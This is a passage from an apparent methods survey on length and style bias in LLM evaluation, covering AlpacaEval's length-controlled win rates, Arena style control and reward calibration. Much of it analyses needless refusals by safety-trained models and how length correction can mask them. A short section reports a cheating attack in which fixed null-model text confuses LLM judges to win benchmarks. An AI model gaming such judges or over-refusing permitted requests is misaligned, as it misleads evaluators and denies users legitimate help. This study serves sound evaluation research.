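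That criticism compares two different quantities. A length-controlled win rate estimates the verdict at equal length, while the people in the third column saw answers of unequal length and reacted to the difference. Their verdict on concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6% when the reference was also short. The last column is a fairer comparison, and the length-controlled win rate differs from it by about 6, 2 and 10 points. It is still less accurate than matching, but the error is much smaller than the paper suggests.

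In the last row, the same answers score 70%, 58% or 49% depending on which correction is applied, if any, so the quality prompt looks like a large improvement, a modest one or none at all. The prompt asked for more detail, and the two corrections remove different amounts of the credit given for that detail.

Matching also shows how much of a training gain comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested models from the TÜLU 2 family before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and is also used for safety training. DPO made the answers about 80 words longer. It raised the smallest model's win rate by 4.7 points against the fixed reference but by 3.2 points against length-matched references, about a third less. For the largest model, the gain fell from 8.3 to 7.0 points, about a sixth less.

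The lengths are matched only roughly, so a 210-word answer can be compared with a 390-word reference. The references may also differ in quality, because a simple question does not need 900 words, and a reference that GPT-4 had to stretch to that length may be easy to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that changing an answer's length can change its quality.

Matching can fail altogether when a safety method leaves few answers of comparable length. Suppose the original model writes 300 to 500 tokens on each of 100 prompts. The safer version refuses 30 prompts in 20 tokens, answers 60 in 100 to 250 tokens and answers only 10 at the original length. Comparing only answers of similar length leaves 10 prompts, probably those on which the safety method did the least. Singhal and colleagues had the same difficulty with WebGPT.

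AdapAlpaca avoids empty ranges by having a reference for each one, but does not solve the problem of refusals. A 20-token refusal falls in the 0–200 word range, where the reference is a real answer. The refusal will usually lose, and matching by length leaves that loss in the win rate.

### Editing finished answers

Prompts change many features of an answer at once. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) instead edited answers that a model had already written, changing one feature at a time. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. The answers came from a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the best of those they tested.

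For one edit, the researchers changed an important fact in every answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". For the others, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers with instructions to keep all factual claims. The table shows how much of its original score the model lost.

| Edit | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
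| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Compression hurt the model's evaluation almost five times as much as a factual error did. This ratio depends on how strong each edit was, so it is not a general measure of how style trades off against truth. One false statement is a small change to a long answer, while extreme compression affects every sentence and may remove explanations that a reader needs. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is a cheap model that may also have missed some of the errors. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when measuring a safety method by win rate, because a method that makes answers shorter could lower the win rate more than one that makes them wrong.

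Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate five qualities along with their overall preference. Across models, the correlation with the overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations are weaker evidence than the edits, because a judge that already favors an answer may rate it highly on everything. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with the overall score.

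If judges mostly reward style, their rankings should agree poorly with tests that have checkable answers. Feuer and colleagues compared the rankings of eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM, which use questions with known answers, correlated at 0.94 with each other. Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM judge, correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. With only eight models, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.40 correlation would run from about −0.4 to 0.9. The researchers therefore also built SOS-Bench, a much larger test that combines 19 existing benchmarks and has more than 150,000 items. They report that judge preferences did not correlate with its measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. A high win rate after safety training is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its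 knowledge, and it cannot replace a safety test.

### Rewriting twice

Using a language model to edit answers has a weakness. A model that is told to change only the length may also fix spelling, tidy the layout or make the tone more formal. The experiment then measures all of these changes together. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel the unwanted changes, which is to rewrite each answer twice. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, measures how a reward model responds to one attribute. For length, it works as follows:

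1. Label each answer as long or short.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to the opposite length and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back to the original length.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model and ignore the original's score.
5. Subtract the score of the short rewrite from the score of the long one, and average the differences over all answers.

For an answer *y* that was long at first, the difference is

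*R*(Re(Re(*y*, short), long)) − *R*(Re(*y*, short)),

where *R* is the reward and Re(*y*, *w*) is a rewrite of *y* to length *w*. For an answer that was short at first, it is

*R*(Re(*y*, long)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, long), short)).

The rewriting model fixes the spelling and tidies the layout of both texts in each comparison, so these changes cancel in the subtraction. The average difference can differ between answers that were originally long and those that were originally short, so the method reports an average for each group as well as the overall average.

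Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should not matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. The reward model dislikes typos, so a careless analysis will conclude that it dislikes vowels. The paper gives the scores for two of the reviews:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
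| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

A naive comparison of the two originals estimates the effect of starting with a vowel as −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. This is still wrong because the rewriting model also corrected the typos without being asked. Comparing each review's two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, which is close to the true effect of about zero. In the full experiment, the first two estimates likewise got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

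When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite. They conclude that the length bias of reward models may be mostly an artifact of naive evaluation. Eight randomly chosen answers in their appendix, though too few to establish a result, show how this can happen. Comparing originals with first rewrites suggests that length raises the reward by 0.019 on average, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.002. Several of the originals were informal posts with sloppy formatting, and the rewriting model cleaned them up as it lengthened them.

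The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction, and that they add the same amount to the reward whatever the attribute's value. Both assumptions are plausible for typos and vowels, but the first is doubtful for length. A model that shortens an answer removes details. When it lengthens the result again, it cannot recover them, so it may add filler or new claims. The estimate then measures the effect of whatever text the rewriting model adds. This may be why the estimated effect is so small here, while GPT-4's detailed answers did so well with Hu and colleagues' judge.

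Double rewriting is cheap enough for routine use. Rewriting each of 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. The method also applies to judges that compare two answers, because the proof for reward models covers them too. A researcher could use it to test whether a judge's verdict on a safety-trained model depends on the model's tone or formatting, as long as someone reads a sample of the rewrites.

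### Padded refusals

Length can also affect the safety result. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* recommends training models on refusals that explain why a request is harmful, instead of a fixed apology. These refusals are longer and contain more safety-minded language, so an LLM judge might rate them safer for superficial reasons. As a control, the researchers paired each harmful prompt in AdvBench, a standard test set, with two ready-made refusals, a terse one and one padded with text that added no content. The judge gave both the safest score on its scale from 1 to 5.

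A control like this requires only another run of the judge, with no training and no new answers from the model. However, a terse refusal already gets the best possible score, so padding could not improve it. The control shows that padding does not make a refusal look worse, but it cannot show whether safe-sounding text would make a harmful answer look better. A more sensitive version would add the same padding to answers that partly comply and check whether their harm scores fall. For win rates, the judge could compare the terse and padded refusals directly, which would reveal a preference even if both were perfectly safe.

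The study also examined 998 refusals written by its models. Refusals averaged 71 words from the model trained on explanations and 17 words from the model trained on fixed refusals, yet both groups had a mean harm score of 1.09. Longer refusals had slightly higher harm scores (a correlation of 0.208), which is the opposite of what a bias toward longer refusals would produce. But 96.3% of the refusals received the safest score, so the correlation depends on about 37 responses.

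### The experimenter's token limit

Researchers also control length when they set the maximum number of tokens a model may generate. The limit affects safety results because a judge can only assess the text it receives. A low limit can make a model look safe if it would have given harmful instructions after an initial warning, or unsafe if it would have refused after initially agreeing.

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors, fixes the number of generated tokens for this part of the test. Without a common limit, two papers could report different attack success rates for the same model and attack.

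Many evaluations still use low limits on response length. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested a defense that detects harmful prompts and then steers the model's internal activity toward refusal. In one model, it reduced an attack's success rate from 98% to 5%. The test limited responses to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. That is enough to see whether the model starts by refusing, but much shorter than a full set of instructions. Only a test at several limits, such as 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens, can show whether the model keeps refusing.

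In the same study, a competing defense had an attack success rate of 100% because it pushed the model into repetitive text, which the judge counted as compliance. Only 10.5% of the responses passed a check for coherence. The defense had mostly stopped the model from producing usable answers of any kind, whereas a 100% rate would normally mean that it had failed to stop harmful ones.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* limited its AdvBench responses to 100 tokens. The explanatory refusals in its training data averaged 117 words, so the limit probably cut off many responses from the model trained on them. The paper's figure of 71 words per refusal is therefore likely too low, and the judge scored any truncated responses without their endings.

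Low token limits can hide changes in side metrics too. Suppose a model normally writes 400 tokens and a safety method shortens its answers to 300. With a limit of 100 tokens, both versions write 100, so a latency test shows no speedup, and a judge comparing them sees only their opening paragraphs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists generation settings, which include the token limit, among the details researchers should record so that others can repeat a safety evaluation. The share of responses that reach the limit is also worth reporting, because a limit that cuts off 2% of answers matters far less than one that cuts off 80%.

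## Length-controlled win rates: regression on automatic judgments

Matching references and rewriting answers both require new text and new verdicts. Dubois and colleagues instead correct for length using only the verdicts a judge has already given. They fit a statistical model to estimate how strongly length influenced those verdicts, then calculate the length-controlled win rate, which is the predicted win rate if every answer were as long as the baseline's. This reduces how much a model gains from verbosity, but it can also hide refusals of harmless prompts, because those refusals are short and the correction can attribute their losses to length.

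### The regression

The data are the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The judge and the fixed baseline *b* are both based on GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model *m* on instruction *x* as

logistic[(*θ*ₘ − *θ*ᵦ) + *φ* × tanh(Δ/*s*) + (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*ᵦ) × *γ*ₓ],

where logistic(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into a probability, and 0 into 50%. The symbols have these meanings:

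- *θ*ₘ − *θ*ᵦ is how much better the evaluated model is than the baseline overall.
- Δ is the length of the evaluated model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of this difference across instructions.
- *φ* is how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.
- *γ*ₓ is how hard instruction *x* is for the baseline, and *ψ*ₘ − *ψ*ᵦ is how much the evaluated model's results depend on that difficulty.

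The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so extra length matters less and less. The length feature is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.995 for an answer three standard deviations longer.

After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and average over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × mean of logistic[(*θ*ₘ − *θ*ᵦ) + (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*ᵦ) × *γ*ₓ].

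As an invented example, suppose there is no instruction term, the model term is −0.5, and *φ* is 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's then wins with probability logistic(−0.5 + 0.76), or about 56%. At equal length, it wins with probability logistic(−0.5), or about 38%.

The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction with one regression on all the models on the leaderboard, fixing *ψ*ₘ − *ψ*ᵦ at 1. They then keep these difficulties and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so a new entry on the leaderboard does not change the older scores. But two versions of one model can then get different values of *φ*, so the scores before and after safety training may be corrected by different amounts.

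The formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. Most other corrections, such as dividing by length, lack these properties.

The size of the correction depends on how strongly length affects the verdicts, so it is not a fixed penalty on long answers. If length had no effect, *φ* would be about zero and the score would barely change. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) speaks of a penalty when it attributes a model's low AlpacaEval score to answers about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's, but the correction removes only the advantage that the regression attributes to length.

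### Tests against verbosity and human rankings

Dubois and colleagues told six models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with standard answers. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Raw: verbose | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Controlled: verbose | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
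| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

The correction works very well for Mixtral and fairly well for the baseline, whose range shrinks from 41 points to 10. It helps much less with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose range falls only from 13.8 points to 12.2. The paper's measure is more favorable because it divides the spread of each model's scores by their size, and the controlled scores are higher. By that measure, sensitivity to the prompt falls from 25% to 10%.

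Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out things the user needed. Either way, the controlled score still depends on the length a model aims for. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a Llama model trained to obey length limits, whose controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length. A safety method that shortens answers can therefore lower a controlled win rate by several points.

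The other main test compares model rankings with those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, with a bootstrap *p*-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Proprietary models mostly rose because they tended to write less. The June 2023 GPT-4 rose 20 places, while several open models trained on preferences dropped 8.

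Later data make the improvement look less certain. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with three Arena rankings:

| Arena ranking | Correlation with raw win rate | Correlation with controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| August 2024, with more models | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.917 | 0.969 |

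The gain nearly disappears with the unadjusted August ranking and returns when the human ranking is also adjusted for length, as one would expect if voters like longer answers too. If so, length control brings the judge closer to what people would choose at equal length, but not necessarily to what they actually choose. All these correlations come from models that differ greatly in quality, so they are little evidence of whether a two-point change between two versions of one model is real.

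Removing the effect of length is a debatable goal because human annotators often prefer longer answers. The AlpacaEval documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, reports that a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time. A single annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. This preference may reflect a bias in the annotators, as the documentation suggests, but longer answers may also have been more useful.

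### Truncation and two simpler corrections

A developer can raise a model's length-controlled score by cutting its bad answers short, because the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4's answers. They kept the answers that compared well with the baseline's and were about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The truncated set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. They then added regularization, which penalizes large values of the length coefficient *φ* during fitting, so that the model term has to account for more of the losses. This lowered the controlled win rate to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw one, and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

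"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also tests two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference.

| Metric | Gain from truncation (points) | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
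|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The length-balanced rate is easy to exploit because half of the score can depend on a few good answers that are longer than the baseline's. The length-normalized rate resists truncation better than the regression but does somewhat worse on the other two tests.

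### How refusals can vanish

Truncated answers look much like refusals, but they can occur without anyone intending to cheat. No published study appears to have tested length control on refusals, so the following result is derived from the formula using invented numbers, not from an experiment.

Suppose the judge is indifferent between a safety-trained model and the baseline on 80% of the prompts, where their answers have the same length. On the other 20%, the model writes a short refusal and loses. Its raw win rate is

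0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%.

The length difference is zero for the answers and some negative number −*d* for the refusals. Its standard deviation is 0.4*d*, so the length feature is 0 for every answer and tanh(−2.5), or −0.99, for every refusal. Without the instruction term and regularization, the regression's two remaining coefficients can fit both groups perfectly. A model term of zero gives 50% on the answered prompts, and a very large *φ* gives almost 0% on the refused ones. Setting the length term to zero then gives logistic(0) = 50% for every prompt, so the controlled win rate is 50%, the same as if the model had never refused.

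The regression attributes each refusal's loss to its short length. It therefore predicts the win rate of a good answer at equal length, even though making a refusal longer would not turn it into an answer.

Regularization limits the inflation. With a penalty on *φ* alone, the controlled win rate in this example must be between 40% and 50%, and a stronger penalty brings it closer to 40%. In the truncation test, the penalty removed about 62% of the inflation. If it removed the same share here, the controlled win rate would be about 44%, but the share depends on the data and could be quite different.

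The instruction term can also preserve some of the loss, since the researchers do not set it to zero. It does so only if the model mostly refuses instructions on which other models also do badly against the baseline. Alarming words often trigger over-refusals, and these words probably have little to do with an instruction's difficulty.

The error can become much larger if the real answers also differ in length from the baseline's. In the next table, the baseline always writes 400 tokens. The safety-trained model refuses 20% of prompts, using 20 tokens each time. The judge gives each refusal a 2% chance of winning and each real answer a 50% chance. Only the length of the real answers changes between rows, so the raw win rate stays the same.

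| Length of the model's real answers | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate without regularization |
|---|---|---|
| 320 tokens | 40.4% | 99.6% |
| 400 tokens | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| 480 tokens | 40.4% | 23.9% |

The refusals make the judge seem extremely sensitive to length, so the regression overcorrects. It raises the win rate far too much if the real answers are shorter than the baseline's, and lowers it far too much if they are longer. The example is extreme because all the real answers have the same length, which leaves the refusals as the only evidence about *φ*. In real data, answers vary in length, which would pull *φ* toward a more sensible value. But the example shows that refusals can distort a controlled win rate in either direction.

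A researcher can avoid most of the problem by fitting the regression only to the prompts that the model answered and then counting refusals as losses. In the first example, this gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%. It also helps to report the refusal rate and the win rate among answers separately, since changes in the two can offset each other in the combined figure.

### Lengths outside the observed range

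The table also illustrates a more general weakness, which can occur even without refusals. The regression can estimate the win rate at equal length only if the model sometimes writes answers about as long as the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this condition, which statisticians call positivity. If a model always writes more than the baseline, its score at equal length is an extrapolation.

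The paper describes a suspected case of poor length overlap, in which training on a stronger model's answers made a Llama model's responses 1,883 characters longer on average. The model's controlled win rate then looked disproportionately high compared with its result on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, but the researchers did not confirm that poor overlap was the cause. The paper proposes prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers until their lengths overlap with the baseline's. This is sensible but requires new answers and verdicts, which removes the regression's main advantage.

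Length control barely changes win rates when the compared outputs have similar lengths. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) reports that raw and controlled win rates agree within one or two points. Translations of the same text probably have similar lengths, so this agreement is weak evidence about chat, where lengths vary more.

### Null models

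The closest experimental evidence on short, useless outputs comes from an attack on the benchmark. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same fixed text whatever the instruction. The successful texts confused the judge about which parts of its input were the answers to compare, without answering anything themselves.

| Output | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
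|---|---|---|
| Best verified real model at the time | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Hand-written fixed text | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| Fixed text improved by automated search | 76.9% | 86.5% |

Length control raised the win rates of the two cheating texts, by 17 points for one and almost 10 for the other. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the texts being short. The correction compensated the texts for being short, although longer versions would still not have been answers.

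This supports one claim in the refusal derivation, that the regression can credit a short output for quality it would not have at any length. It does not test the rest of the derivation, because the fixed texts won most of their comparisons, unlike ordinary refusals, which lose theirs.

In the same study, fixed texts containing only self-praise had length-controlled win rates below 1%, because every output was bad and the regression had no good answers of normal length to extrapolate from. A model that refused everything would also get a very low controlled score. Length control is more likely to hide refusals when a model refuses some prompts and answers the rest well, as a typical over-cautious model does.

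The attack also worked on two other automatic benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, so the weakness is in the judge. Neither rewording the judge's prompt nor filtering out improbable text reliably stopped it.

### Correcting a reward model's scores

AlpacaEval's regression requires many instructions and models with known identities. Huang and colleagues developed a correction that works on any batch of scored answers, including those that developers use in training. They assume that a reward model's score for an answer *y* is the sum of its true quality and a bias that depends only on its length:

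*r*(*y*) = *r**(*y*) + *b*(length of *y*).

To estimate the bias, they use locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, with more weight on the closest ones. The fitted value *r̂* is roughly the average score at that length. The corrected difference between two answers is then

[*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)] − [*r̂*(length of *y*₁) − *r̂*(length of *y*₂)].

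After the correction, an answer gets a high score only if it beats other answers of about the same length. The method needs no new training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the best variant raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The method also worked on GPT-4's AlpacaEval verdicts, where its correlations with the three Arena rankings were within 0.006 of those for length-controlled win rates.

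The correction's main assumption is that true quality does not depend on length, which is false for refusals of harmless prompts. Suppose real answers of about 400 tokens have an average reward of 2 and refusals of about 20 tokens have an average reward of −1. The correction subtracts this 3-point difference, so a typical answer and a typical refusal tie. A developer training on the corrected scores would have removed most of the pressure against needless refusals. Huang and colleagues offer a constant for subtracting less of the estimated bias when the assumption fails, but someone has to notice the failure and choose the constant.

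They also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. The table shows two of their four combinations of language model and reward model.

| Model and training | Controlled win rate | Mean length (characters) | Average on eight capability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| With original rewards | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| With corrected rewards | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
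| Gemma 2 9B, before DPO | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| With original rewards | 63.2% | 2,106 | 55.3 |
| With corrected rewards | 70.5% | 1,780 | 58.3 |

The correction gave higher win rates with shorter answers. But even with corrected rewards, Gemma's capability average fell by 5.4 points while its length-controlled win rate rose by more than 23. If a safety paper reports only a length-controlled win rate, readers could miss a loss like this.

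### Removing length bias during training

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning to be verbose. ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, does this in the reward model. As Huang and colleagues describe it, ODIN gives length and quality separate outputs, so a developer can train on the quality output alone.

DPO has no separate reward model. Its implicit reward *r* for an answer is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, compare two ways to include length, where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer:

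- subtract a penalty, *r* − *α*|*y*|, as Park and colleagues proposed in 2024
- divide by length, *r*/|*y*|, as in a method called SimPO

In their experiments, dividing by length shortened a DPO-trained Llama model's answers from 2,169 to 1,942 characters on average. The raw win rate stayed at about 42%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. The raw win rate alone would not have shown that the model did as well as before with about a tenth less text.

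A length penalty can also favor refusals. With the penalty of 0.001 per character that Huang and colleagues tested on reward models, a 2,000-character answer loses 2 points and an 80-character refusal loses 0.08. Whether this difference matters depends on the scale of the rewards, which varies between reward models. For one of the eight reward models they used to rank language models, the same penalty had no effect.

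In *SERL* (2025), a model learns by comparing its own answers. A comparison counts only if the two answers are similar in length, and among these pairs, winners shorter than the losers get more reward. Filtering by length avoids any assumption about how length affects quality. But it would discard most comparisons between a refusal and a full answer, so the model would get little direct feedback that it should have answered.

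Length bias remained a problem for ordinary training methods. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most tested methods raised the raw win rate, but many lowered the length-controlled win rate.

### Use in 2026

Researchers still use length-controlled AlpacaEval. *SP^2DPO* (2026) follows the official procedure, and *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark as its main evidence for a new variant of DPO. Its best model has a win rate of 48.3% with length control and 46.1% without, compared with 46.4% and 44.5% for standard DPO.

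Chen and colleagues also take a higher controlled rate relative to the raw rate as a sign that their method exploits length less than DPO does. They found this pattern in 14 of 16 training configurations. They may be right about their models, whose answers were also shorter than DPO's in 12 configurations. The same inference would be risky for a safety method. In the refusal example, the controlled rate exceeds the raw rate by up to 10 points only because the model refuses harmless prompts.

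The benchmark is out of date. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard last changed on December 27, 2024, and its highest score belongs to a null model. The software gained a GPT-4.1 judge in August 2025, but its scores are not comparable with the published ones. Some tools also omit the length correction. EvalScope, for example, reports only the raw win rate, according to its *alpaca_eval* documentation, so a paper that gives an "AlpacaEval score" without further detail could mean either the raw or the length-controlled win rate.

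No single benchmark has become dominant. Klu considers Arena-Hard-Auto and the human votes on Arena better maintained. Chen and colleagues note that the original Arena-Hard had no length-controlled score. Version 2 includes one, which it calculates by adding response length to the regression that turns pairwise verdicts into ratings.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this option to compare ways of controlling length during reinforcement learning. Its method, QGLAS, scored 20.4 on hard prompts by the standard calculation and 17.3 with length control. Training for quality alone produced much longer answers and scored 16.6 with length control, while two competing methods scored 14.1 and 16.9. QGLAS leads the closer competitor by only 0.4 points, which is too little to establish by itself that QGLAS writes better answers.

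## Human votes: style control and the effect of refusals

AlpacaEval's designers checked their rankings against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The research group LMSYS ran the early site, which later became LMArena and then Arena. Human voters also tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers, so Arena corrects its ratings with a regression similar to AlpacaEval's. Arena's regression treats refusals differently, however, because it estimates one effect of length for all models.

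### From votes to ratings

Arena calls each comparison a battle. It turns battles into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise results. Every model has a strength *β*, and model A beats model B with probability

logistic[*β*(A) − *β*(B)].

A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Each battle is one row of data, with 1 in the left model's column, −1 in the right model's column and 0 elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if it loses. The published Arena scores are the fitted strengths on a larger scale.

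The regression can compare two models even if they were never paired in a battle. If A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%, the regression predicts that A would beat C in 69%.

Arena picks the models for each battle at random, although new and leading models appear more often. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the regression reweights the battles so that this uneven sampling does not bias the scores. The plain ratings are therefore close to the results of a randomized experiment on whole models. They measure the total effect of all the differences between two models, including how often each one refuses.

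### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024. It adds four features to the regression: the length of the answer in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The probability that A wins becomes

logistic[*β*(A) − *β*(B) + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄],

where each *γ* is the strength of voters' preference for one feature, and each *z* is a rescaled version of

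(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B).

Dividing by the sum expresses the difference relative to the two answers' combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. AlpacaEval's length feature uses the difference in tokens, so it would be the same for both pairs.

Because of the division, an answer with one header and an answer with thirty both score 1 against an answer with no headers. A plain-text refusal therefore gets the lowest possible value on every kind of formatting its opponent uses.

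LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with Markdown alone and with length alone:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect of the style features. If one unit of the rescaled length feature is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer wins about 56% of battles between equally strong models. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, which suggests that voters who seemed to like lists mostly liked the long answers that contain them.

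### Which models rose and fell

The table shows how the ranks of five models changed in August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, no control → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
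| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell furthest, which fits the suspicion that their high ratings depended heavily on presentation. LMSYS also names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank was sixth before and after the correction. Five models shared sixth place in the uncorrected ranking, so a small change in score could move a model several places. Arena now gives each model a unique rank, along with the range of ranks that its confidence interval allows.

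Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the Markdown correction than from the length correction, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's shift depends on both the coefficient and how much its style differs from its opponents' style. So a safety method that only strips formatting could noticeably change a model's plain rating, even though formatting matters little on average.

### Emoji and sentiment

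In 2025, Arena added "sentiment control", which extends the regression with the number of emoji and the tone of each response. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone into five classes from very negative to very positive. With these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Llama was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

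Very positive responses beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, in 54% of battles, probably because some visitors ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative.

Sentiment control may also remove part of the penalty for refusing. The classifier's instructions describe a negative tone as slightly dismissive or mildly critical, which fits many curt refusals. If the classifier labels these refusals negative, sentiment control attributes some of their losses to tone and raises the ratings of models that refuse often. Arena has not published a test of this.

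### From option to default

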